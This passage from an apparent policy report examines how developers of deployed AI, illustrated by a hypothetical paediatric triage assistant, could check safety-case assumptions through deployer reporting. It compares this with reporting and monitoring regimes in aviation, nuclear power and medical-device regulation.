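Rao and colleagues conclude that information sharing between organisations is immature. One participant asked what companies should report up and down the chain, and in what circumstances. Others said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. These comments show what practitioners see as problems, but not how common those problems are. The organisers chose the participants in the two smaller workshops for their knowledge of monitoring, so these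 participants' employers probably do more monitoring than most.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, on 100 indicators of what a developer discloses. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers separately scored each indicator and agreed on 89% of the scores.

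The average score was 25% for usage data and 29% for impact, a category covering which products and customers use a model. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. The average across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the test became harder, with 55 new indicators and stricter versions of some others.

IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, scored at least 80% on both usage data and impact, but both say they lack information from deployers about how heavily customers use their models and for what. They could still score well because a company can earn a point by disclosing that it doesn't have a figure and naming the party that does. A developer can therefore be very transparent about usage and still be unable to test its own assumptions about it.

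The index covers public disclosure, and deployers may tell developers more in private. The statements from IBM and Writer suggest that this doesn't happen much, at least with those two.

There has been some progress since. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also covers 13 organisations. The review divided four practices, including sharing usage information, into 19 processes, according to AIhub's *report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Partnership on AI rates the past year's progress on sharing usage information as significant among the leading companies and moderate at best among the rest. It also finds that developers that host their own services can track use without compromising privacy. However, this tracking doesn't capture information that only a clinic has.

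Reports from further down the chain seem to have improved less. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), practices such as activity logs, feedback channels and flaw reports from application developers are inconsistent and rarely standardised. Pratt and Tanjaya blame this partly on the lack of agreed templates and responsibilities, which lets each organisation say that reporting is somebody else's job.

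### Why deployers stay silent

If a clinic reports that it accepted 12% of recommendations unread, an injured patient's lawyer could use that report, and the clinic can't later claim it didn't know. The vendor also has a reason not to ask for the report, because reading it would show the vendor that its safety case rests on a false assumption. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers disclose less about risks than about capabilities partly because disclosure could lead to lawsuits.

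The vendor can promise not to suspend or sue a clinic over a breach that the clinic reports itself and then corrects. As an invented example, suppose that admitting a breach costs a clinic £2,000 in extra work and restrictions, and that an audit has a 5% chance of exposing a breach it hides. A clinic that considers only money will admit the breach if exposure would cost it more than £2,000 / 0.05 = £40,000, which the vendor could hardly collect from a small clinic. If the promise and some help with correcting the problem cut the cost of admitting it to £500, the threshold falls to £10,000. Doubling the number of audits would halve either threshold. But the promise doesn't bind patients or courts, so only legislation could protect the clinic from a patient's lawsuit.

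A bank may not want its supplier to learn how it assesses loans, particularly if the supplier also serves its rivals. Clinics have less reason to worry about trade secrets. Having a third party collect the reports and release only totals would address much of this concern. However, Stein and colleagues note that where governments have offered complete confidentiality for monitoring products after release, commercial interests have conflicted with public safety. If the third party discovered that one vendor's assistant was sending seriously ill children home, it would need to be free to warn people. It should state that exception in advance, even though some clinics will then report less.

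Deployers also commonly refuse in order to protect their customers' privacy, and sometimes the law requires them to. Pratt and Tanjaya point out that companies that build applications have usage data, but privacy restrictions may prevent them from sharing it. The one-page return avoids most of this problem by using counts. The main exception is the description of near misses, which could identify a patient at a small clinic, so the clinic should describe the error and leave out the patient's details.

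Many deployers may not think reporting is worth the work. One participant told Rao and colleagues that customers have no incentive to pay for monitoring features unless they see the point of them. Another said that internal approval for a field study can take months. The vendor can fill in what it already knows and keep the rest of the report short enough for the deployer to finish in about half an hour. It can also send back something useful, such as the clinic's override rate next to the rates of similar clinics. Pratt and Tanjaya found that model developers rarely disclose how they respond to feedback, which is unlikely to encourage people to send more.

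The vendor could also offer a discount to clinics that send their returns. Clinics would get the discount whether or not they filled in the returns honestly, so the vendor would still need the audits. The discount should not depend on good figures, because that would reward clinics for understating the number of children.

A stricter option is to suspend clinics that send nothing. This would end the problem of silent clinics, but the vendor would lose their fees, and the clinics could move to a competitor that doesn't ask for returns. They would have less reason to move if every vendor had to ask for the same return.

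## Aviation and nuclear power: operators' records checked against design figures

US airlines' duty to report comes from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, rather than from a purchase contract, so they can't avoid it by buying their aircraft elsewhere. Manufacturers have a separate duty to report, and the FAA can order every operator of an aircraft type to fix a fault. For long flights over water, manufacturers must also compare the actual rate at which engines stop with a limit set in the regulations. This is probably the closest match to testing an assumption in a safety case.

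### From an airline's report to a binding order

Section 121.703 of the US aviation regulations (eCFR) lists 17 kinds of failure, malfunction or defect that an airline must report. They include fires in flight, false fire warnings, cracks larger than the manufacturer or the FAA accepts, and emergency exits that fail, including during training. The airline must also report anything else it believes has endangered or may endanger an aircraft. It must not withhold a report because some details are missing.

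According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024), the FAA's predecessor added the list of specific events because operators found an earlier rule ambiguous. That rule only required them to report failures that endangered an aircraft or could have. The agency kept this general wording alongside the list to cover failures that nobody had thought to include. A clinic's report to the triage vendor could likewise combine fixed counts with a line for anything else that worried the staff.

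| Who reports to the FAA | What triggers the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | One of the 17 listed problems, or anything else it thinks dangerous | 96 hours after the end of a 24-hour reporting period |
| Airline | Other flights interrupted by mechanical trouble, and engines removed early | The 10th of the next month |
| Airline with long-range twinjets | Engine shutdowns, diversions for mechanical reasons, unexpected changes in thrust | 96 hours |
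| Manufacturer | One of 13 kinds of occurrence caused by its product, such as an engine failure | 24 hours after it determines that a reportable failure has occurred |
| Manufacturer of long-range twinjets or their engines | Nothing, as the report is routine | Monthly |

The manufacturer's 24 hours start only when it has determined that a reportable failure occurred, so a slow investigation delays the report. The FAA also exempts manufacturers from reporting failures that they attribute to improper maintenance or use. These may be the most informative failures for testing an assumption about use. If the triage vendor had the same exemption, it could classify harm to a child as improper use and report nothing, even though the case would be a reason to check the 1% ceiling. The exemption matters less in aviation because the airline has to report the failure anyway, and "personnel error" is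 one of the causes it can give.

Airlines report more about equipment than about people. An airline has to report which emergency procedure the crew carried out, but not how long the crew took to recognise the problem. Boeing misjudged that time on the 737 MAX.

FAA engineers sort the incoming reports, following the FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023). An urgent danger leads to an emergency order, and the full analysis comes afterwards. If the risk is negligible, the engineers keep the report in case a trend appears. For most of what remains, they estimate the harm to expect if nobody does anything:

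fleet risk = average severity × probability per flight × flights remaining in the fleet's life

Suppose a fault occurs once in 2 million flights, one occurrence in ten causes a crash, and the fleet has 10 million flights left. The FAA should then expect 0.5 crashes over those flights. The engineers also calculate the risk per flight, because a small fleet can have a low total even if each flight is dangerous. If part of the fleet flies differently from the rest, they should assess it separately so that its risk isn't hidden by an average, as the risk at a few family clinics could be.

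A review board meets if the risk reaches two thirds of the level at which the FAA normally requires a fix. When the board finds an unsafe condition that needs correcting, the FAA usually publishes a proposal and then an airworthiness directive, as the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains. A directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on how airlines fly the aircraft. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, an operator that hasn't complied with a directive breaks the law every time it flies the aircraft.

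All this depends on FAA staff handling the reports properly. The agency cancelled its instructions on how to do this in 2011 and did not replace them until March 2024, though airlines still had to report throughout. When it issued the new instructions, it admitted that management of the data had become "very inconsistent".

### Engine shutdowns on long twin-engine flights

If one engine of a twinjet stops over an ocean, the other has to carry the aircraft to the nearest suitable airport. Regulators once required twinjets to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, but by about 2000 twinjets were routinely flying up to 180 minutes away, according to Defense Daily. Approval for such flights is called ETOPS (extended operations) and specifies the longest diversion allowed.

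The approval assumes that engines rarely stop in flight. Section 21.4, the FAA's *ETOPS reporting requirements*, quantifies this assumption. Aircraft and engine manufacturers must report every in-flight shutdown in the world fleet, whatever its cause, except planned ones in training. They also report the average shutdown rate over the past 12 months and list the airlines that fly ETOPS routes, with each airline's flying hours and number of flights. The FAA can let them report quarterly if the rate stays low enough.

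The FAA put these limits into its regulations in January 2007 with *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (Federal Register, 2007). The eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* gives separate thresholds for airlines' own fleets.

| Longest diversion allowed | Manufacturer's limit, world fleet | Airline's threshold, own fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, or 0.02 once all airlines have made the required corrections | 0.05 |
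| Up to 180 minutes (207 in the North Pacific) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Longer | 0.01 | 0.02 |

These are shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. A limit of 0.02 therefore allows one shutdown in every 50,000 hours that an engine runs.

The limits are stricter for longer diversions because the remaining engine must run longer on its own. On an eight-hour flight at the 0.02 limit, the chance that one of the two engines stops is about 16 × 0.00002, or 0.032%. If the diversion takes three hours, the chance that the other engine stops too is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.006%. Multiplying the two gives about one double failure in 52 million flights. Because the shutdown rate enters twice, doubling it quadruples the risk, to one in 13 million. Halving it would allow a diversion four times as long at the same risk.

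Suppose the world fleet has 400 twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year. They accumulate 3.2 million engine-hours a year, so the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours allows 64. If the manufacturer counts 80, the rate is 0.025. A true rate of 0.02 would produce 80 or more shutdowns only about 3% of the time, so the engines have probably become less reliable than the approval assumed.

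An airline with ten of these aircraft has only 80,000 engine-hours a year. If its engines' true rate is 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, well inside the world-fleet limit, it should expect 0.8 shutdowns a year. It would still have a 19% chance of at least two, enough to put its measured rate at 0.025 or more, above that limit. The chance of at least three, enough to exceed the airline's threshold of 0.03, is about 5%. Airlines' looser thresholds therefore reduce false alarms, whether or not that was the FAA's reason for them. An airline that exceeds its threshold must review its whole operation and report to the FAA within 30 days.

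The calculation of double failures assumes that the engines fail independently. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines can invalidate the calculation without changing the shutdown rate much. The FAA therefore restricts work on both engines during one maintenance visit. If such work is unavoidable, a different technician must work on each engine or a second qualified person must supervise. In either case, someone must then test the result. When an airline has too many shutdowns, its review must also look for shared causes.

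A manufacturer can win approval by first building up a record in service. The FAA's *Appendix K* normally requires 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet, about what 31 twinjets accumulate in a year if each flies 4,000 hours. That is limited evidence that the engines meet the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. The limit allows five shutdowns in those hours, and engines with twice the permitted rate would have a 7% chance of having five or fewer. The monthly reports after approval are therefore part of the evidence for the original claim.

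Manufacturers can also get approval for a new aircraft without first building up this record. They must then track a wider set of problems for the first 250,000 engine-hours and, for twinjets, until the shutdown rate is within the limit and stable. These problems include leading indicators such as precautionary reductions in power, engines that are harder to restart in flight, and unscheduled engine removals for faults that could lead to a reportable event. The manufacturer must propose a solution to each problem, such as a change to the design, the factory process or the maintenance procedure.

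If the rate is too high, the manufacturer must send airlines whatever instructions are needed to bring it down. Section 21.4 does not withdraw the approval automatically, so people can still disagree about how to respond to a breach. The section also gives the manufacturer no power to demand records from airlines. The manufacturer presumably gets them through support and maintenance contracts, and airlines have good reason to cooperate because they need the approval for their routes. The triage vendor's clinics would have a similar reason if they could use the assistant only while the vendor had enough data.

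### Replacing assumed flying with recorded flying

Repeated loads weaken metal, so the safe life of an airframe depends on how pilots fly it. Designers have to assume a mix of missions before the aircraft has flown. The US Air Force checks that mix under its Aircraft Structural Integrity Program, described in the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-1530D (2016).

The first inspection schedule is based on how designers expected aircraft to accumulate damage, according to a handbook published by AFGROW, a project that makes software for predicting crack growth. Two programmes then supply real data. A loads survey records the forces and conditions that the fleet meets in service, and individual aircraft tracking estimates the damage to each airframe. Editions of the standard have called for a first survey lasting at least three years, with an annual review of whether to repeat it. EverySpec's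 *DI-MGMT-81450A, Data Item Description* (2007), a since-replaced specification for the survey report, calls for engineers to consider updating the assumed loads once the data are statistically stable and differ enough from the design.

An invented example shows how the recalculation works. Suppose an airframe has a life of 29,000 units, an hour of high-altitude cruising uses one unit, and an hour of low-level flying uses 20. The designers assume that 10% of flying is low-level.

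average damage per hour = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 units

The expected life is 29,000 / 2.9, or 10,000 hours. If the survey finds that 25% of flying is low-level, the average rises to 5.75 units an hour and the expected life falls to about 5,000 hours. Engineers call this way of adding up damage Miner's rule. It is simpler than the crack-growth analysis the Air Force uses, but both depend on the mix of flying.

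The fleet average can still be wrong for a particular aircraft. An aircraft that has flown 2,000 hours, 40% of them at low level, has used 17,200 units, which the designers expected it to use in about 5,900 hours. Its operator can inspect it earlier or move it to gentler missions. Other aircraft may have flown more hours but need less attention.

This is the same calculation as the operational profile, with damage in place of failures. Engineers can redo it for a new mix of flying because they have estimates of the damage each kind does. The triage vendor can't do that yet because it has no failure rate for children.

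### Flight data that crews agree to share

Mechanical reports contain little about how pilots normally fly. To learn this, many airlines copy data from their aircraft after ordinary flights and search it for unusual events, such as landing approaches that are too fast or too steep. The US version is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance.

These programmes can test assumptions about crews that nobody could test from accident reports. For example, airlines tell crews to abandon an approach if the aircraft is still too fast or too high near the ground, but flight data has shown that crews usually land anyway. A safety argument that relied on crews following this instruction would therefore be much weaker than it looked, even at an airline that had never had a landing accident.

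Pilots would have good reason to oppose such monitoring if it could get them fired. Airlines therefore remove names from the data and often let only a small group identify a crew. The group may include a pilots' union representative, who can ask the pilots what happened without involving their manager. For approved US programmes, the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish pilots or airlines, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Federal law also restricts public disclosure of safety information that airlines share voluntarily.

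The triage vendor could set up something similar for approval times. A clinicians' association could hold the names, ask why someone approved 40 recommendations in two minutes, and tell the vendor only the reason. But the vendor can't promise that a medical regulator won't punish the clinician, whereas in aviation the regulator makes that promise itself.

Confidentiality can also keep a manufacturer from learning that its assumptions are wrong. For example, an airline may find that crews respond slowly to a warning when the manufacturer assumed they would respond quickly. Sharing anonymous totals between airlines and manufacturers would help, but totals may omit the details needed to explain a rare event.

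### Failure rates and reviews at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and other equipment. One input is how often an emergency diesel generator fails to start. A new plant has few records of its own, so its engineers start with the average from similar plants and update it as records accumulate.

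A simple version treats the industry average as if it were a certain number of earlier starts:

updated rate = (earlier failures + new failures) / (earlier starts + new starts)

Suppose the industry average is one failure in 200 starts, and the engineers give it the weight of 200 starts. The plant tests each of its two diesels every month for five years and records 3 failures in 120 starts. The updated rate is 4 / 320, or 1.25%, which lies between the industry's 0.5% and the plant's 2.5%.

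Engineers must judge how much weight to give the industry average, and a heavy weight can hide a problem at the plant. If they treat the average as 10 failures in 2,000 starts, the plant's three failures in 120 starts raise the estimated failure rate only from 0.5% to 0.61%. But diesels that failed at the industry's rate would have three or more failures in 120 starts about 2% of the time. Engineers should check whether the plant's diesels have a problem before averaging its record with the industry's.

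The change from 0.5% to 1.25% matters more when the two diesels back each other up. If they fail independently, the chance that neither starts rises from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 6,400. Shared causes can matter more than this increase. If 5% of failures affect both diesels, perhaps because someone put the wrong oil in both, shared causes alone give a 1 in 4,000 chance that neither starts, even at the original 0.5% rate. Risk assessments include such common-cause failures separately. The triage assistant and the clinician are also meant to back each other up, but a clinician who trusts the assistant will tend to repeat its mistakes.

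Regular tests give a nuclear plant a record of how its emergency equipment performs, even if no emergency occurs. Similarly, planting wrong recommendations in the triage queue gives the deployer a record of how often clinicians catch them.

Updating failure rates corrects the numbers in an argument but may not change its structure. UK nuclear operators must also review the whole safety case, normally every ten years, as a condition of their site licences. In this periodic safety review, the operator compares the plant with modern standards, examines how it has aged, and considers what has gone wrong there and elsewhere. The operator must then show that the plant can run safely until the next review or say what it will change. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses the result.

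A review like this could find the triage vendor's missing assumption about patients who speak through relatives, which no indicator was measuring. But the vendor would need a review much more often than every ten years, because its software changes every few months.

When a reactor exceeds a known limit, its operator acts without waiting for the periodic review. In 2018, inspections at Hunterston B in Scotland found more cracks in one reactor's graphite core than its safety case allowed. The reactor stayed shut until the regulator accepted a new safety case in 2020. EDF, the operator, could make this comparison because it had access to the core and a written limit for the cracks.

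### What AI lacks

An aircraft manufacturer can list every airline that flies its twinjets on long routes. The triage vendor can list its clinics, but the laboratory behind the assistant may not know those clinics exist. The developer of an open-weight model may have no list at all, and without one it can't calculate its coverage.

Aircraft and their parts also keep the same identity over time. An airline reports the aircraft, the failed part and, where known, the time since its last overhaul. A clinic that reports a bad recommendation may not know which version of the model produced it. Even if it did, the vendor would have to restart its count after each major update instead of keeping a 12-month average, and so would have less data for each version.

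Engine-hours are a fairly consistent measure of exposure, although a short flight puts more strain on an engine per hour than a long one. AI has no equally good unit, because one task may take a single request or hundreds. For the triage assistant, a consultation is a better unit than a request, but consultations about coughs and about chest pain carry very different risks. If the clinics recorded which cases turned out to be urgent, the vendor could count those instead, which would more directly measure exposure to the harm it wants to prevent.

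Airlines and nuclear operators need licences, so a regulator can make reporting a condition of the licence. Most firms need no licence to use AI, but clinics often need one to practise medicine, and a health regulator could make the monthly return a condition of that licence. In some respects, firms using AI could report more easily than airlines, because software can record every session automatically and a vendor that hosts its own product can change it for every customer within a day.

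## Medical devices: reporting duties on hospitals and studies after approval

US hospitals have a legal duty to report some of the harm that medical devices cause. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, dates this duty to November 1991. The duty covers much less than the triage vendor's monthly return because it applies only after a death or serious injury. But hospitals report to the manufacturer as well as the regulator, so the company that assessed the device's safety should hear from the people who used it.

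### What hospitals and manufacturers must report

The rules are in Part 803 of the federal regulations on food and drugs. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the main duties.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days after learning of it |
| Hospital | A serious injury of the same kind | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
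| Hospital | Summary of the year's reports | FDA | 1 January |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that calls for urgent action to protect the public, or one the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 work days |

"Hospital" here includes nursing homes and outpatient centres for surgery, diagnosis or treatment, but not physicians' offices, so many of the triage vendor's clinics would have no duty to report. If the child with meningitis had died in hospital, the hospital's 10 days to report would start when it had information that, in the FDA's words, "reasonably suggests" a device may have contributed. But the hospital's staff may never have heard of the triage assistant, and the clinic that used it may be exempt from reporting.

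Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody, though they can. If a nurse overrules a routine recommendation for a patient with chest pain, the vendor may have to tell the FDA once it finds out, but the hospital has no duty to tell the vendor.

Part 803 counts user error as one of the ways a device can contribute to harm. This is stricter than the FAA's rule, which lets aircraft manufacturers leave failures they attribute to improper use out of their reports. If a clinician approves a device's wrong recommendation without reading it and the patient is seriously injured, the vendor can't avoid reporting the injury by blaming the clinician. The report is also evidence about whether clinicians check the recommendations.

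A hospital with no deaths or serious injuries to report should not send an annual summary, according to *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The FDA therefore can't tell whether a hospital that sends no summary had no such events or didn't look for them.

These duties apply only to medical devices, and the legal definition excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions. One test for the exclusion is whether the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. Vendors of triage software that patients use directly would probably struggle to qualify for the exclusion. A vendor that did qualify would be relying on clinicians' review both to keep patients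 safe and to stay outside the reporting rules.

### How much goes unreported

In 1986, before hospitals had this duty, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. The more serious the problem, the less likely the FDA was to hear about it.

The 1991 duty did not solve the problem. The FDA inspected 17 hospitals after contaminated endoscopes infected patients and surgical tools called morcellators spread undetected cancers. In 2016 it announced that some of these hospitals had failed to report deaths or serious injuries, and some lacked adequate reporting procedures.

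Many events don't even reach the hospital's own records. The US health department's inspector general studied harm to hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Staff had entered only 14% of the events into their hospital's incident system, mostly because they didn't consider the rest reportable. The study covered all kinds of harm, not just harm from devices, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests the triage example's capture rate of one in ten is not especially pessimistic.

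The people who do report problems with AI devices may be unable to tell what went wrong. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. In about a quarter, the AI may have contributed to the problem. Another third contained too little information to tell whether it had.

Reports also contain little information about how devices are used. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports about such devices. Only 7% concerned how people had used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as the rest. Mistakes in use may be rare and dangerous, but it seems at least as likely that staff report their own mistakes only when a patient has been hurt. In that case, the reports would understate how often an assumption about use is false.

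The FDA planned to move device reports to a new database in May 2026. The move may make the reports easier to search, but it can't add reports that were never submitted or show how often people used each device.

### Studies, registries and clinical follow-up

Manufacturers can also study how a device performs without waiting for a complaint. The FDA can require such a study as a condition of approving a high-risk device. It can also order one later, under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, for devices whose failure would probably have serious consequences for health.

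A registry goes further and records every patient who receives a device and what happens to them. England and Wales have one for artificial joints. The official benchmark there was that no more than 10% of artificial hips should need replacing within ten years. In 2010 the registry's data showed that surgeons had replaced 12–13% of DePuy's ASR hips within five years, and DePuy recalled them worldwide. A surgeon who saw two or three failures could have put them down to bad luck, but the registry could calculate a failure rate because it also recorded the hips that hadn't failed. In 2011 the FDA ordered 21 manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips like the ASR to study their own products.

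For the triage assistant, the vendor could telephone 1,000 randomly chosen patients each month, a week after their consultations. If the assistant gives an urgent case a routine appointment in 2 of every 100,000 consultations, the calls would find one such failure about every four years, so they would be nearly useless for measuring failures. For that, the vendor would need something like a registry that links every consultation with later hospital admissions. The calls would be much better for finding out how people use the assistant. If 5% of consultations go through a relative, about 50 patients a month would say so, even if nobody had complained and such consultations were missing from the safety case.

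Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers' ordinary duties come close to a legal requirement to test their assumptions about how a device is used. Each manufacturer must have a surveillance plan with indicators and thresholds, which resemble safety performance indicators. It must also plan clinical follow-up or justify not doing it. One stated purpose of follow-up is to find systematic misuse or off-label use, so that the manufacturer can verify the device's intended purpose.

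Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must also write a periodic safety report, at least once a year for the higher-risk classes and at least every two years for the class below them. The report estimates the size and characteristics of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. The triage vendor would have to estimate how many patients are children. But if the share was 6% instead of 1% and the vendor checked only once a year, the assistant could give about 60 additional urgent cases a routine appointment before the vendor found out. The vendor would still need its monthly sample, which it could write into the surveillance plan. The reporting intervals may change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation.

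The EU regulation puts these duties on the manufacturer but doesn't entitle the manufacturer to a clinic's files. Under the regulation, member states are to encourage hospitals and patients to report incidents, but whether hospitals must report depends on national law.

Great Britain's new post-market surveillance rules for medical devices took effect on 16 June 2025. They add a new part to the UK's 2002 device regulations, according to *Medical devices post-market surveillance requirements* (2025) from the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices. Digital Health's *MHRA issues guidance on medical device surveillance regulation* (2025) describes wider data collection, summary reports and shorter deadlines for reporting serious incidents. As in the EU, the duties fall on manufacturers, who now have 15 days to report most serious incidents, about half the previous limit.

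MHRA's *First major overhaul of medical device regulation comes into force* (2025) traces the rules partly to an independent safety review, which examined, among other things, the mesh that surgeons implant to support pelvic organs. The review could not find out how many women had received mesh, so nobody could calculate how often it caused harm.

### A sepsis model that did worse in hospital

Hospital records can show that a developer's claim is wrong even when no single patient's case looks unusual. Epic, which supplies electronic record systems to many US hospitals, offered those hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculates a score from a patient's record every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

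Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They measured how often the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Epic reported 76–83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%.

They also calculated what would happen with an alert threshold in the range that Epic recommended:

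| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false. Incident reports would have been a poor way to discover this, because when the model gives no alert and a doctor recognises sepsis a few hours later, nobody has an obvious incident to report. Wong and colleagues needed the hospital's records of scores and outcomes for all the patients, including those who never triggered an alert.

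Epic objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals should do before switching the model on. If Epic was right, its accuracy figures depended on the assumption that each hospital tunes the model to its own patients. Epic could have tested this assumption by asking its customers what tuning they had done.

Different definitions of sepsis may also explain part of the gap. One hospital's result also may not hold elsewhere. Lyons and colleagues (2023) later tested the model in nine hospitals of another network and found figures from 55% to 73%. The model tended to do worse in hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients.

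### Two safety cases for one product in England

In England's health service, two standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require both the manufacturer and the organisation that deploys a health IT system to assess its risks. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018.

Under DCB0129, the manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer and manages clinical risk throughout development. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists the manufacturer's main documents as a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The hazard log records what could go wrong, how serious and how likely it is, and which controls reduce the risk. Under DCB0160, a hospital or clinic goes through the same process for its own use of the product, with its own safety officer, hazard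 log and safety case.

The assumption that a clinician checks every triage recommendation might pass between them like this:

| Document | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Vendor's hazard log | Hazard: an urgent case gets a routine appointment. Control: a clinician reads every recommendation before approving it |
| Vendor's safety case | The remaining risk is acceptable if clinics apply this control |
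| Clinic's hazard log | The same control, with the name of whoever is responsible and a plan for Saturdays, when no clinician is on duty |
| Clinic's safety case | Evidence that the control works, such as rotas, training records and the share of planted errors caught |

This resembles the application conditions in railway signalling, but the clinic has to explain in writing how it will meet each condition. The clinic may also notice hazards that the vendor missed. For example, a receptionist who helps with the clinic's hazard log could point out that many patients speak through a relative.

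The two organisations can still misunderstand each other. *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6*, by the consultancy Safehand, reports that people on its courses are often confused by two columns in NHS England's template, "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". Suppose the assistant sends 20 urgent cases in every 100,000 consultations to a routine appointment, and clinicians catch nine in ten of these errors. The vendor might enter the remaining 2 as the initial risk, because it counts the clinician's check as an existing control. A clinic that reads this as the risk before any checks will then count the clinician's check a second time and get 0.2, a tenth of the true rate.

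Vendors also need information from clinics. If a clinic records in its hazard log that nobody checks recommendations on Saturdays, it should update its own safety case, but the vendor won't update its safety case unless the clinic tells it. Neither standard requires clinics to send vendors regular counts of anything. The vendor could use its contracts to ask for each clinic's hazard log and any later changes to the entry on clinicians' checks. It would then learn about different clinics' arrangements before anyone was harmed. It would still need to test whether those arrangements worked, since a busy clinic might copy the vendor's wording into its own log.

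Official pages differ on how binding the standards are. NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* calls compliance mandatory, and NHS England's guidance for organisations that adopt a product, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, calls it legally required. But NHS England's review explains that health and care bodies must only "have regard to" the current versions, meaning they must take them into account and need a good reason to depart from them. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law so that new standards can impose a duty to comply (since July 2025) and can extend that duty to IT suppliers (since February 2026). NHS England expects future versions to use these powers.

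Many organisations may not have followed the current versions of the standards. In January 2025, clinical safety officers warned that past failures to comply could put patients at risk, according to a Digital Health report carried by Mediformatica. Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety experts. All wanted to keep the requirements mandatory. They identified AI governance as a gap, wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live, and thought the current ways of enforcing the standards were insufficient.

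NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* announced a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that the consultation asked whether other standards should replace the two. The focus groups had already concluded that none could. NHS England will publish a summary of the responses and its approach to revising the standards, and it may release some new guidance and templates sooner. The most useful revision for the triage vendor would probably be a short standard report from deployers to manufacturers, tied to the controls that each clinic has accepted.

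### The FDA's questions about AI in use

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asks how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to the request, developers test many of these devices mainly on past records or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. Performance can drift when patients, clinical practice or input data change, and it can also depend on how staff use the device.

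The FDA's questions covered much of what the triage vendor would need to decide, such as which indicators to use, where to get the data and what should trigger a closer look. The agency was particularly interested in methods that hospitals and clinics already used at scale. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that the agency thinks the technology is promising for patient care but may introduce "unique risks". The paper's options for monitoring include repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of a device's output, and watching for drift. The FDA also asks how a manufacturer should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model. The triage vendor has this problem with the laboratory. Under one proposal, the laboratory could give the FDA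 confidential information about its model, and vendors could refer to that information in their own applications.

The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Suppose the triage vendor has replayed 1,000 old sessions about children without a failure, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 1,000. The FDA lets clinics use the assistant for children if the vendor follows up every case. After another 3,000 children without a failure, the limit falls to 0.75 in 1,000. But if the true rate had been 3 in 1,000, about nine of those children would have been given a routine appointment when they needed urgent care. Accepting the extra uncertainty makes sense only if the vendor hears about such cases quickly enough to stop after the first one or two.

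It is unclear how much of this will become policy. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as a basis for discussion and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the agency might need them for the monitoring proposals. She adds that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges for other devices but has been reluctant to make them. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has since said that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

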